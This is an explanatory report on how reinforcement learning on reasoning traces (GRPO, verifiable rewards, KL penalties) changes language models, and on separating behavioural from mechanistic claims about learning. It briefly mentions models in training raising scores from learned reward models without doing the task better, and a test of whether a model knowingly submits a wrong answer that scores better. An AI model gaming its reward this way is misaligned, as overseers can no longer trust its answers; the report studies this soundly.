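# What reinforcement learning on reasoning traces teaches a language model, and how to tell a change in behaviour from a mechanism

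## How language models are trained on their own reasoning

In reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, a large language model writes out its working on a problem, then its answer. A program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In the basic form of the method, nobody grades the working. The first models to succeed with it were OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the rest of the industry soon prioritised the same kind of training.

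### Predicting and sampling text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It learns to do this in pre-training, when developers run it over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually followed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

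To produce text, the model draws one token at random according to its probabilities, appends it, computes new probabilities for the longer text and draws again. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 78, 20 and 2 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 percent. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

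Sampling temperature matters a good deal when comparing models. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding made its reasoning models repeat themselves and their scores swing between saved versions of the same model, so it tested them at temperature 0.6 and averaged over many attempts per problem. Temperature can also change how much a habit appears to grow during training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo-3 writes "wait" before and after reinforcement learning. The rate rose about two and a half times at temperature 1 and about fifteen times at temperature 0.6.

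The base model is the language model before the reinforcement learning under study, and the RL model is the same model afterwards. The name "base" is misleading because this model may already have learned to reason in writing. DeepSeek says that the pre-training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included a significant amount of written-out reasoning in its mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Developers now often add worked reasoning deliberately, in a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) doubts that any base model with almost no ability to reason in writing still exists.

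A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. In an example from Lambert's textbook, DeepSeek-R1 is asked for a short poem about a goldfish and writes several paragraphs about bowls, fins, sunlight and rhyme schemes before the first line of verse. The trace for a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens. The model samples these tokens the same way as any others, and each becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. A step is a recognisable piece of a trace, such as splitting a problem into cases, checking a result or starting over.

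### One round of training

One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model receives the problem and writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, which includes both the trace and the answer. Sampling is random, so a second rollout will differ from the first. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per problem, at temperature 1, when it trained R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Suppose most of the 16 rollouts for this problem list the eight primes and add them up to 77. One leaves out the 2 and gives 75. Another includes 1 as a prime and gives 78. A third contains an addition error, followed by a remark that something looks off and a second addition that gives 77.

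Next, a program extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the correct one. The score, called a verifiable reward, is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests and can give the 1 only if all of them pass. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, needs a second model that has learned people's preferences, because no program can check whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. DeepSeek did not use learned models to score answers to its reasoning problems, because it had seen that a model in training finds ways to raise its score from them without doing the task better.

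Training rewarded R1-Zero for reaching the correct answer and for putting its working and its answer between the prescribed markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the working, so a rollout that reached the correct answer through two errors that cancelled out would have scored the same as one with no errors.

Finally, the training algorithm compares each rollout's score with the average for its group and adjusts the model slightly to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Training then moves on to new problems. For R1-Zero, each step covered 32 problems and 512 rollouts, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Over that time, R1-Zero went from solving 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, to solving 77.9 percent.

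As Lambert puts it, the algorithm raises the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. Those behaviours need not have helped produce the answers. In the third rollout above, the second addition fixed the mistake, but the reward went to the whole rollout, so the update also favours the remark that something looked off and whatever wording happened to surround it.

### Copying someone else's traces

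Supervised fine-tuning is the other common way to teach a model to reason in writing. Developers collect problems with worked solutions written by a person or another model, then train the model to predict those solutions token by token, as in pre-training. The model doesn't attempt the problems itself, and no program scores its answers. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) contrasts this method, which approximates a fixed outside dataset, with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own output.

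Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can teach a model the same habit for different reasons. Fine-tuning on worked solutions that contain "Wait, let me check that" makes the model more likely to write the phrase, whether or not the check ever caught a mistake. In reinforcement learning, the phrase must first appear in the model's own rollouts, and it becomes more likely when those rollouts score higher than the others in their group.

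DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning because human solutions tend to omit the reflection and checking that a model might benefit from. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its traces were hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single trace. For R1, the company therefore first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand traces that human annotators and another model had reworked into a natural, conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning, followed by further rounds of both. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I" as a result of the fine-tuning. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid manner mostly reflects the company's engineering choices. A reader who saw only R1's traces could wrongly attribute its first-person voice to reinforcement learning.

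This confusion is easy to make because most models are trained with both methods, and some get their reasoning style entirely from distillation, which means fine-tuning on the traces of another model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

By late 2026 such training is routine at the largest developers and takes up much of their computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In his December 2026 lecture, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning on balance now uses more computing power than pre-training. It took about 5 percent as many hours of chip time as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026. Much of that time goes into writing rollouts. Lambert's figures cover all kinds of reinforcement learning, including training on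 tasks where the model uses software tools as well as writing.

### What there is to change inside the model

A weight is one of the numbers that define a model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all work by changing the weights, which stay fixed once training stops, even while the model answers questions. Whatever reinforcement learning taught a model must therefore lie in the difference between the base model's weights and the RL model's. Anyone who has both sets of weights can compute that difference by subtraction, but interpreting it is harder.

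The weights are grouped into layers, and a large model applies dozens of these in sequence. The model first turns each token into a row of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from the row, adds the result to the row and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the row into the scores $z_i$ that it uses to sample the next token. Typically, one part of a layer processes each position in the text separately, and another part, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions.

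Attention heads do this fetching, and each layer has many of them side by side. For the position the model is working on, a head assigns a share of its attention to each earlier token and carries over a blend of information from those with the largest shares. One head might draw mostly on the previous token, another on the last place where the same number appeared. In a standard model, all earlier text except the most recent token can affect the next prediction only through attention heads. If a check on line three of a trace affects the answer on line forty, it must do so through these heads, either directly or by way of the lines in between.

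In this report, "internal activity" means the rows of numbers at each layer and position while the model processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, it differs from text to text. Researchers can record it to see, for instance, whether it differs systematically between lines with and without an arithmetic error. They can also overwrite part of it while the model is writing and see how the output changes. Both methods require access to the model's weights, which outsiders have for DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo-3 but not for OpenAI's o1.

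### The word "Wait"

Partway through its training, R1-Zero was asked for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides twice and got a quartic equation, then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek reports that "wait" was nearly absent from R1-Zero's traces early in training and rose sharply after step 8,000, which it took as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

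*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found that when a base model doesn't write "wait", reinforcement learning rarely introduces it, even while accuracy rises steeply. Reinforcement learning can make the word much more frequent if the base model already uses it, as happened with OLMo-3, which had learned "wait" in an earlier stage of training.

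Suppose a model occasionally wrote "Wait" in its reasoning before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it writes the word far more often, frequently goes on to recheck its work, and solves more problems. The count of "Wait" could rise for any of several reasons. The model may have learned a phrase that was common in successful rollouts. It may be checking more often, using an ability it already had, or checking competently for the first time. Its weights may now contain something that responds to errors and triggers the word. Perhaps the rechecking contributes little and the gain comes from elsewhere in the trace. Some people would go further and say that the model now cares about being right.

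## What is claimed when a model is said to have learned a step

"The model learned to check its work" could refer to any of these changes, and the word "learned" does little to narrow them down. Psychologists have argued about its definition since at least the 1930s. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, ecology and machine learning. Some define learning as a change in behaviour, and others define it as a change inside the animal or machine.

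### A definition that leaves the mechanism out

The psychologist Jan De Houwer and his colleagues define learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. Anyone who says that learning has occurred therefore claims that the behaviour changed, that the environment contained a regularity, and that the regularity caused the change.

A regularity is any pattern that goes beyond one event at one moment. A noise recurring every minute is a regularity, and so is food arriving whenever a rat presses a lever. Someone who jumps at a single loud bang has reacted to an experience but hasn't learned anything in this sense.

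The causal claim is usually the hardest to support. Newborn babies close their hand around anything that touches the palm, and this reflex disappears as they grow. The baby has learned if the reflex disappears because people keep touching the palm, but not if it disappears because the brain matures on its own schedule. Watching babies grow up can't show which explanation is right, so an experimenter would have to vary how often the palm gets touched.

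Sometimes it is unclear which regularity caused a change in behaviour. If a light repeatedly comes on before a dog's meals, the dog starts to salivate at the light. The pairing of light and food may explain this, or having had many meals may be enough to make the dog salivate more. To find out, an experimenter can give a second dog the same number of lights and meals at unrelated times. Training a model on random rewards serves the same purpose, because it breaks the link between what the model writes and how it scores.

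"Cause" here means only that the behaviour depends on the regularity. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it. The exploration had no visible effect until they later put food in the maze. Something in the rats must have carried the effect forward, but the experimenters didn't have to know what it was to show that the exploration mattered. Likewise, R1-Zero receives its rewards during training, and its weights carry their effect forward to when someone asks it a question.

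De Houwer calls his definition "mechanism-free" in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*. He argues that different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition based on storage makes them hard to compare. His definition also doesn't require the change to be an improvement. Under a 1997 machine-learning definition that Barron and colleagues quote, by contrast, a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks improves with experience. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese would count as learned under De Houwer's definition if regularities in its training caused it. The 1997 definition covers the rise in R1-Zero's test scores but not the mixing.

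### When behaviour changes, and how

This definition leaves open the conditions under which regularities change behaviour, such as the kind of system and the amount of repetition. It also leaves open the mechanism by which they do so.

Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rarely introduces "wait" into a model that doesn't already write it, which answers a "when" question. Such answers also help with the "how" question, because any proposed mechanism has to account for them. This finding is easy to explain, since reinforcement learning trains a model only on text it has written itself.

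Johansson (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, distinguishes describing a procedure from claiming that it changed behaviour. In his example, a thirsty rat gets water for turning around when techno plays and for pressing a lever when classical music plays. The experimenter who arranged this still has to find out whether the water changed the rat's behaviour. Similarly, developers who report training a model with verifiable rewards have described a procedure. The rewards did not necessarily produce every difference between the starting model and the released one; R1's habit of writing "I", for example, came from fine-tuning.

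De Houwer and his colleagues warn against treating a behavioural effect as a proxy for a mechanism. Psychologists have often taken conditioning, such as the dog's response to the light, as proof that the animal formed an association in memory. But the pairing might instead lead a person, for example, to believe that the light signals food and to act on that belief. Researchers who took this possibility seriously discovered new conditions under which conditioning occurs.

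Proxies can also lead people to dismiss a real effect. Until the early 1970s, many researchers equated classical conditioning with one mechanism, the unconscious formation of links between stimulus and response. Experiments then found very little evidence of conditioning in people who were unaware of how the events were related. In 1974 the psychologist William Brewer reviewed this work in a chapter titled "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans", and many psychologists lost interest in conditioning. Yet pairing events still changed how people responded, and the experiments had discredited only a theory of how this happened.

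Both mistakes are easy to make with language models. A researcher might find that "Wait" has become three times as common and report that training built an error detector. But the count would be the same if the model had learned to write the word after any long calculation, right or wrong. A second researcher might search for the error detector, find nothing and conclude that the model never learned to check, which is the mistake Brewer's readers made. Reward may well have made checking more common without building an error detector.

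### Learning or programming

In 2022, De Houwer and Sean Hughes extended the definition to machines, genes and groups in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*. They also distinguished learning from damaging or programming a system. This distinction matters for language models because their developers use a program to change the weights. The program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight to make the favoured text more likely, and then makes the adjustments.

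Suppose an engineer edits a model by hand so that "Wait" always gets a higher score. The model will write the word more often, but this isn't learning by De Houwer's criteria, because the engineer programmed the change and no regularity in the model's environment caused it. If someone deletes an attention head and the model starts repeating "Wait" endlessly, the change is damage rather than learning. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward rule but don't specify which steps will become more common. That depends on what the model happens to write and how its outputs score, and a different pattern of scores would produce different behaviour. Gradient training therefore meets De Houwer's criteria for learning. Supervised fine-tuning does too, because the worked solutions contain the regularities.

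Davies's *What is Learning?* is stricter. It lists several features that make an event a good example of learning, one of which is that the system changes itself rather than being changed by an outside force. A language model doesn't calculate its own updates. In the basic method, its score goes to the training algorithm and never enters the text the model reads. The model and the training algorithm together therefore have this feature, but the model alone does not.

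Johansson reports that De Houwer and Hughes let the observer decide where a system begins and ends, so either boundary is acceptable. But the choice affects claims about goals. The training algorithm exists to raise the score, but that doesn't mean the model it produces is trying to do the same.

### Activity counts as behaviour, weights do not

De Houwer and his colleagues define behaviour broadly, as any observable response. This includes salivation and electrical activity in the brain, but not an organism's physical makeup, because that isn't a response to anything.

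Applied to a language model, this distinction oddly counts the model's internal activity as behaviour, because it varies with the text, and the weights as makeup, because they don't.

Suppose a pattern of internal activity responds twice as strongly to arithmetic errors after reinforcement learning, and control experiments show that the reward caused the increase. Under the definition, the model has learned this response in the same sense that it might learn to write "Wait". A researcher could establish this without knowing which weights produce the response or whether it affects the model's text. Many engineers would still call it a discovery about mechanism, because finding it required examining the model's internal activity.

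A functional claim links a response to a regularity in training, and that response may occur inside the model. A mechanistic claim explains how the model's parts produce a response. It is clearer to reserve "behaviour" for the text a model writes and the probabilities from which it samples, and to call everything further inside the model "internal activity".

Including the probabilities also helps with the main objection to De Houwer's definition, which is that a system can learn something without showing it. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, call this the problem of "behavioral silence." Suppose that, at one point in a trace, the base model gives "So" a probability of 90 percent and "Wait" 5 percent, while the RL model gives them 55 and 40 percent. Under greedy decoding, both models write "So" every time, so a reader sees no difference. With sampling at temperature 1, the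 RL model writes "Wait" eight times as often as the base model.

Lövdén and colleagues define learning as a system's processing of information from its environment that changes the system's properties, and so alters its potential behaviour and its reactions to that information. Barron and colleagues likewise treat changed behaviour as evidence of learning, not as the learning itself. De Houwer would reply that hidden learning can show up in behaviour under other conditions, as it did with Tolman's rats. For most claims about reasoning traces, it matters little who is right, since anyone with the weights can read the model's output probabilities directly. The difficult cases are models whose only change is in how they would respond to a prompt nobody has tried.

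### What access to the weights settles

De Houwer and his colleagues also object on practical grounds to defining learning by its mechanism, because nobody knows exactly what changes inside an animal when it learns, or how to detect it. With a language model whose weights are public, we can easily detect every change by subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it.

Detecting a change in the weights is now too easy to be informative, because training changes them whether it rewards correct, wrong or random answers. Researchers still have to find out which changes matter for checking, and what those changes do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, distinguishes between identifying the information a model represents and explaining how the model transforms and combines it to produce behaviour. Researchers often give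 the explanation as a circuit, a set of components and the causal connections between them.

A mechanistic explanation may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it. Even a researcher who can read every weight may therefore find several explanations that fit. Mechanistic claims are still testable, because a proposed circuit can fail to reproduce the behaviour, but other circuits may pass the same test.

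Functional claims are in one respect harder to establish for large language models than for rats, because showing that a regularity caused a change requires repeating the training without that regularity. Anyone can download R1's weights and inspect them, but few people could repeat DeepSeek's training with a different reward. Outsiders can run control experiments on smaller models, but then have to argue that the results carry over. With rats, it is easy to change the reward but hard to inspect the mechanism.

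### Levels of explanation and kinds of evidence

According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reinforcement learning is formally a behaviourist system, and behaviourism treats the learner as a black box whose outputs are the only evidence of learning. This fairly describes how R1-Zero got its rewards, but researchers who study the resulting model have evidence beyond its outputs. Two schemes help to organise that evidence.

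The older scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. For a cash register, the problem is addition, the procedure might be to add columns of digits and carry, and the physical parts might be gears or transistors.

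Ku and colleagues recommend starting with the training objective, because people wrote it and understand it. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction of text, which suggests that a model will do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. We can predict this without looking inside the model. The older model GPT-4 fit this prediction when asked to count the letters in a list: it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29. Lambert's point that reinforcement learning favours whatever correlates with correct answers is the same kind of analysis, and it doesn't identify the procedure the model uses to reach those answers.

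van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, sort evidence into behavioural, representational and mechanistic. One of their examples, Othello-GPT, has all three kinds. Researchers trained this small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It predicted legal moves, which is behavioural evidence that it keeps track of the game. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could recover the position of the pieces. That is representational evidence. Finally, when the researchers altered the internal record of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This last result is mechanistic evidence, because it shows that the model uses the record. Information that a probe can read may otherwise play no part in what a model does.

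A simple probe worked only when the researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A search for an "error detector" could fail for a similar reason, if the model represents its own mistakes in categories that people don't expect.

van Duijn and colleagues call their levels similar but not identical to Marr's. His concern what there is to explain, and theirs concern how to gather evidence, so the two don't line up one to one. Ku and colleagues, for example, use patterns of errors, which are behavioural evidence, to infer a model's algorithm.

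To study checking, a researcher could plant an error in a trace and see whether the model corrects it. A probe could then test whether the model's internal activity differs after correct and incorrect lines. If it does, the researcher could induce the "incorrect" activity after a correct line and see whether the model rechecks it. Experiments of this last kind are the most convincing but the rarest. They require access to the weights, so most use small models and narrow tasks.

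### Six claims in one sentence

"The model learned to check its work" can express at least six claims.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Checking is more common after reinforcement learning. | The base model checks just as often on the same problems with the same sampling settings. |
| The reward caused the increase. | Checking increases just as much when scores have nothing to do with the answers. |
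| The ability to check is new. | The base model already catches errors in some of its attempts, or with a different prompt. |
| The checks help produce correct answers. | Accuracy is the same when a researcher removes the checks. |
| A named internal part changed, and it produces the checks. | The part works the same way in both models, or the RL model checks just as well without it. |
| The model checks because it aims to be right. | The model knowingly gives a wrong answer when that answer will score better. |

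The first two claims could be true and the other four false. In that case, reward would have made an existing behaviour more frequent, but that behaviour would contribute nothing to the answers.

Even the claim about frequency depends on how checks are counted. If a base model makes two checks in a trace of 1,000 tokens and the RL model makes six in a trace of 3,000, checks per trace have tripled but checks per token haven't changed. The count also depends on the definition of a check. A search for "Wait" will miss a check that begins "Substituting back into the equation", and will count cases where the model writes "Wait" and then carries on as before.

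If checking increases just as much when the scores are random, the link between reward and correct answers didn't cause the increase. Some other regularity in the training may have caused it. In that case, the model has still learned to check more often in De Houwer's sense, but the claim was wrong about what it learned from.

Whether an ability is new depends partly on what counts as having it. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a given occasion. A child may fail a test because the question confused her, and a base model may fail one because it can't produce the required format. A base model might also catch a certain kind of error only once in 10,000 attempts. Two researchers who agreed about every measurement could still disagree about what reinforcement learning did in that case.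 One could say it made an existing ability reliable, and the other that the base model didn't have the ability because nobody could use it.

The claim that checks help is about the finished model, and it can be true whatever caused the checks. Suppose that, on 100 problems, checking corrects eight wrong answers and makes three right answers wrong. Without the checks, the model would get five fewer answers right. If checking instead corrected five answers and made five others wrong, removing it would leave accuracy unchanged, even though it had affected ten answers. An unchanged score is therefore evidence that checks don't help overall, but it doesn't show that the model ignores them.

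The claim that RL taught a named part of a model to perform a step combines two assertions: that the part helps perform the step, and that training changed what the part does. Either can be false while the other is true. For example, an attention head might trigger rechecking in the RL model but have done the same in the base model. Training would then have changed something else, perhaps whatever activates the head. Removing the head might also have no effect because another part can do the same job. That result would show that the model can recheck without the head, but the head might still contribute when it is present.

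The claim about what the model aims for goes furthest beyond the training record. Rewarding correct answers explains why checking became more common, and some alignment researchers say that reward "chisels cognition" into a model, but neither establishes what the model is trying to achieve. During training, being right and scoring well nearly always coincide. To test which one the model aims for, a researcher could give it a problem with an answer key that gives the wrong answer, and tell it that the key determines its score. If the model works out the correct answer but submits the one from the key, being right isn't its main aim. It might be aiming for the score, or following an instruction it thinks the key implies. It might also have no aim beyond that problem.

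## Working out which steps the training will strengthen

Lambert points out that reinforcement learning raises the likelihood of whatever correlates with correct answers. A short derivation turns this into a precise formula, which we can use with a few measurements of the base model to predict which steps will become more common.

### The policy gradient

Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a complete attempt made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The model writes $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training aims to raise the average reward,

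$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

which for a single problem is the model's success rate.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ lists how fast $J$ changes with each weight. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so differentiating gives a sum of $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over every text the model could possibly write. Nobody can compute that sum. But $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, and this identity turns the sum into an average over attempts the model does write:

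$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled attempts, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before token $t$. Each term in the inner sum is the direction of weight change that most increases the log-probability of one token, given the tokens before it. The algorithm can therefore sample an attempt, score it, and shift the weights towards producing all of its tokens, in proportion to the score.

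As it stands, the formula never pushes down the probability of a wrong attempt. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward changes this. The average gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all attempts must sum to 1, so equal pushes on all of them cancel out. If $b$ is the average reward, the reward minus $b$, called the advantage, is positive for correct attempts and negative for wrong ones.

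DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO estimates the average from the other attempts at the same problem. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

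where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Every token in rollout $i$ gets the same $A_i$.

GRPO also limits how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its value when the rollout was sampled. A second term, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, penalises distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over attempts sampled from the current model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the current model produces more text that the reference model would rarely produce. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, much smaller values are common, and some developers drop the penalty.

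### A group of eight rollouts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two positive advantages and six negative ones sum to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage of a correct rollout as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and that of a wrong one as $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of rollouts in the group that are correct. The rarer outcome therefore has more influence per rollout. A single success in a group of eight gets +2.65, and a single failure gets −2.65.

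If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about its answers. At a success rate of 25 percent, this happens in about one group in ten. On hard problems, it usually happens. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model got no reward on 42 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and on 79 percent of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of training lowered these figures by only about two percentage points. A step that would help only on problems the model never solves therefore gets no reinforcement from them.

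In the group with two successes, each token of a correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, whether it belongs to the decisive substitution, a repeated line or a "Wait". The token's weight in the update can still depend on the length of the trace. *DeepSeekMath* first averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a token in a 3,000-token trace has a third of the weight of one in a 1,000-token trace. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries now average over all tokens in the group, which gives them equal weight. Two teams that both report using GRPO may therefore reinforce behaviour found in long traces to different degrees.

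### How an idle step gains

A step is idle if it makes no difference to whether the answer is right. Suppose "Let me double-check" appears in four of the eight rollouts and is idle in all of them. If one of the four is correct and three are wrong, their advantages add up to $1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx 0$, so the update neither strengthens nor weakens the phrase overall. If both correct rollouts contain it, along with two wrong ones, the total is about +2.31 and the update strengthens the phrase. The total is positive whenever the rollouts containing the step succeed more often than the group as a whole.

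In a group of eight, that can easily be luck, which averages out over many groups. If writing "Let me double-check" at some point makes no difference, continuations with and without it succeed equally often, so the pushes on that choice cancel in the long run.

An idle step can still gain steadily by following from an earlier choice that does help. Suppose a model usually double-checks after setting up an equation but rarely after guessing, and that equations work better than guesses. Training makes equations more common, and the double-checking comes with them. If training simply reweights whole traces according to their reward, the share of traces containing the step starts to change in proportion to

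$$c\,(1-c)\,(R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}})$$

where $c$ is that share at the outset and the two $R$ terms are the success rates of traces with and without the step. The formula is the same whatever causes the difference in success.

GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, the rollouts sampled for the same problem, so a phrase that the model writes mostly on easy problems isn't reinforced just because those problems are easy. Anyone looking for steps that training is likely to strengthen should therefore compare success rates with and without the step separately for each problem. Pooling the problems would mix in the correlation between the step and problem difficulty, which GRPO removes.

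### Two strategies

Suppose the model has two strategies for solving a problem. With strategy A, it sets up an equation and gets the answer right 60 percent of the time. With strategy B, it tries out values and gets the answer right 30 percent of the time. It uses A for 20 percent of its attempts and B for 80 percent, so its overall success rate is $0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.36$.

Give each strategy a score, or logit, and let the model turn the logits into shares in the way it turns token scores into probabilities. Write $w_A$ for A's share and $R_A$ for its success rate. Raising A's logit slightly raises A's share at a rate of $w_A(1-w_A)$ and lowers B's share at the same rate. The gradient on A's logit is therefore $w_A(1-w_A)(R_A - R_B)$, which simplifies to the form that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional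 Policies*, use for any number of strategies:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_A} = w_A\,(R_A - J) = 0.2 \times (0.60 - 0.36) = 0.048$$

Here $\eta_A$ is A's logit. The gradient on B's logit is $0.8 \times (0.30 - 0.36) = -0.048$. One update with a step size of 1 would raise A's share from 20 percent to about 21.6 percent. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.48, which roughly doubles the gradient.

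Training strengthens a strategy if it earns more reward than the current average, and does so faster or slower depending on how often the model already uses it. If the model used A in only 1 percent of attempts, the gradient would be 0.003, sixteen times smaller, even though A would be just as good. If the model never used A, the gradient would be zero.

### Where the training would settle

The gradient gives the direction of the first update. To find where training with a KL penalty would end, we need the distribution that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. It has a simple form. Multiply the reference model's probability for each option by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, then rescale so that everything sums to 1:

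$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum that does the rescaling. The proof is short. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the objective for any distribution $\pi$ equals $\beta\,[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)]$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice.

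If $\beta = 0.1$ and the model can change only how often it uses each strategy, with the success rates fixed at 60 and 30 percent, then the options are the two strategies and the reward for each is its success rate. A's weight is $0.2 \times e^{6} \approx 80.7$ and B's is $0.8 \times e^{3} \approx 16.1$, so A's share is $80.7 / 96.8 \approx 0.83$. Overall accuracy rises from 36 to 55 percent.

Suppose instead that the model can also pick out the correct traces within each strategy. The options are now individual traces, and $e^{1/0.1} \approx 22{,}026$ multiplies the probability of each correct one. Correct traces using A made up 12 percent of the original attempts, and correct traces using B made up 24 percent. Almost no wrong traces remain, so accuracy is above 99.9 percent and A's share is $12 / 36$, or one third.

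The answers differ because a correct trace scores 1 whichever strategy it uses, so A's only advantage is that fewer of its traces are wrong. If the model can eliminate wrong traces directly, that advantage disappears, and it uses A and B in the same proportions as among its correct traces before training. If it can't distinguish correct from wrong traces within a strategy, it can avoid B's mistakes only by no longer using B.

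| $\beta$ | Share of A if the model can only choose the strategy | Accuracy | Share of A if it can also pick out correct traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38% | 25% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 55% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.04 | 99.8% | 60% | 33% | over 99.9% |

When the penalty is strong, A's share is about the same in both cases, because the 0.048 sets the initial direction of both. Early growth in A's share is therefore weak evidence of which kind of change is under way.

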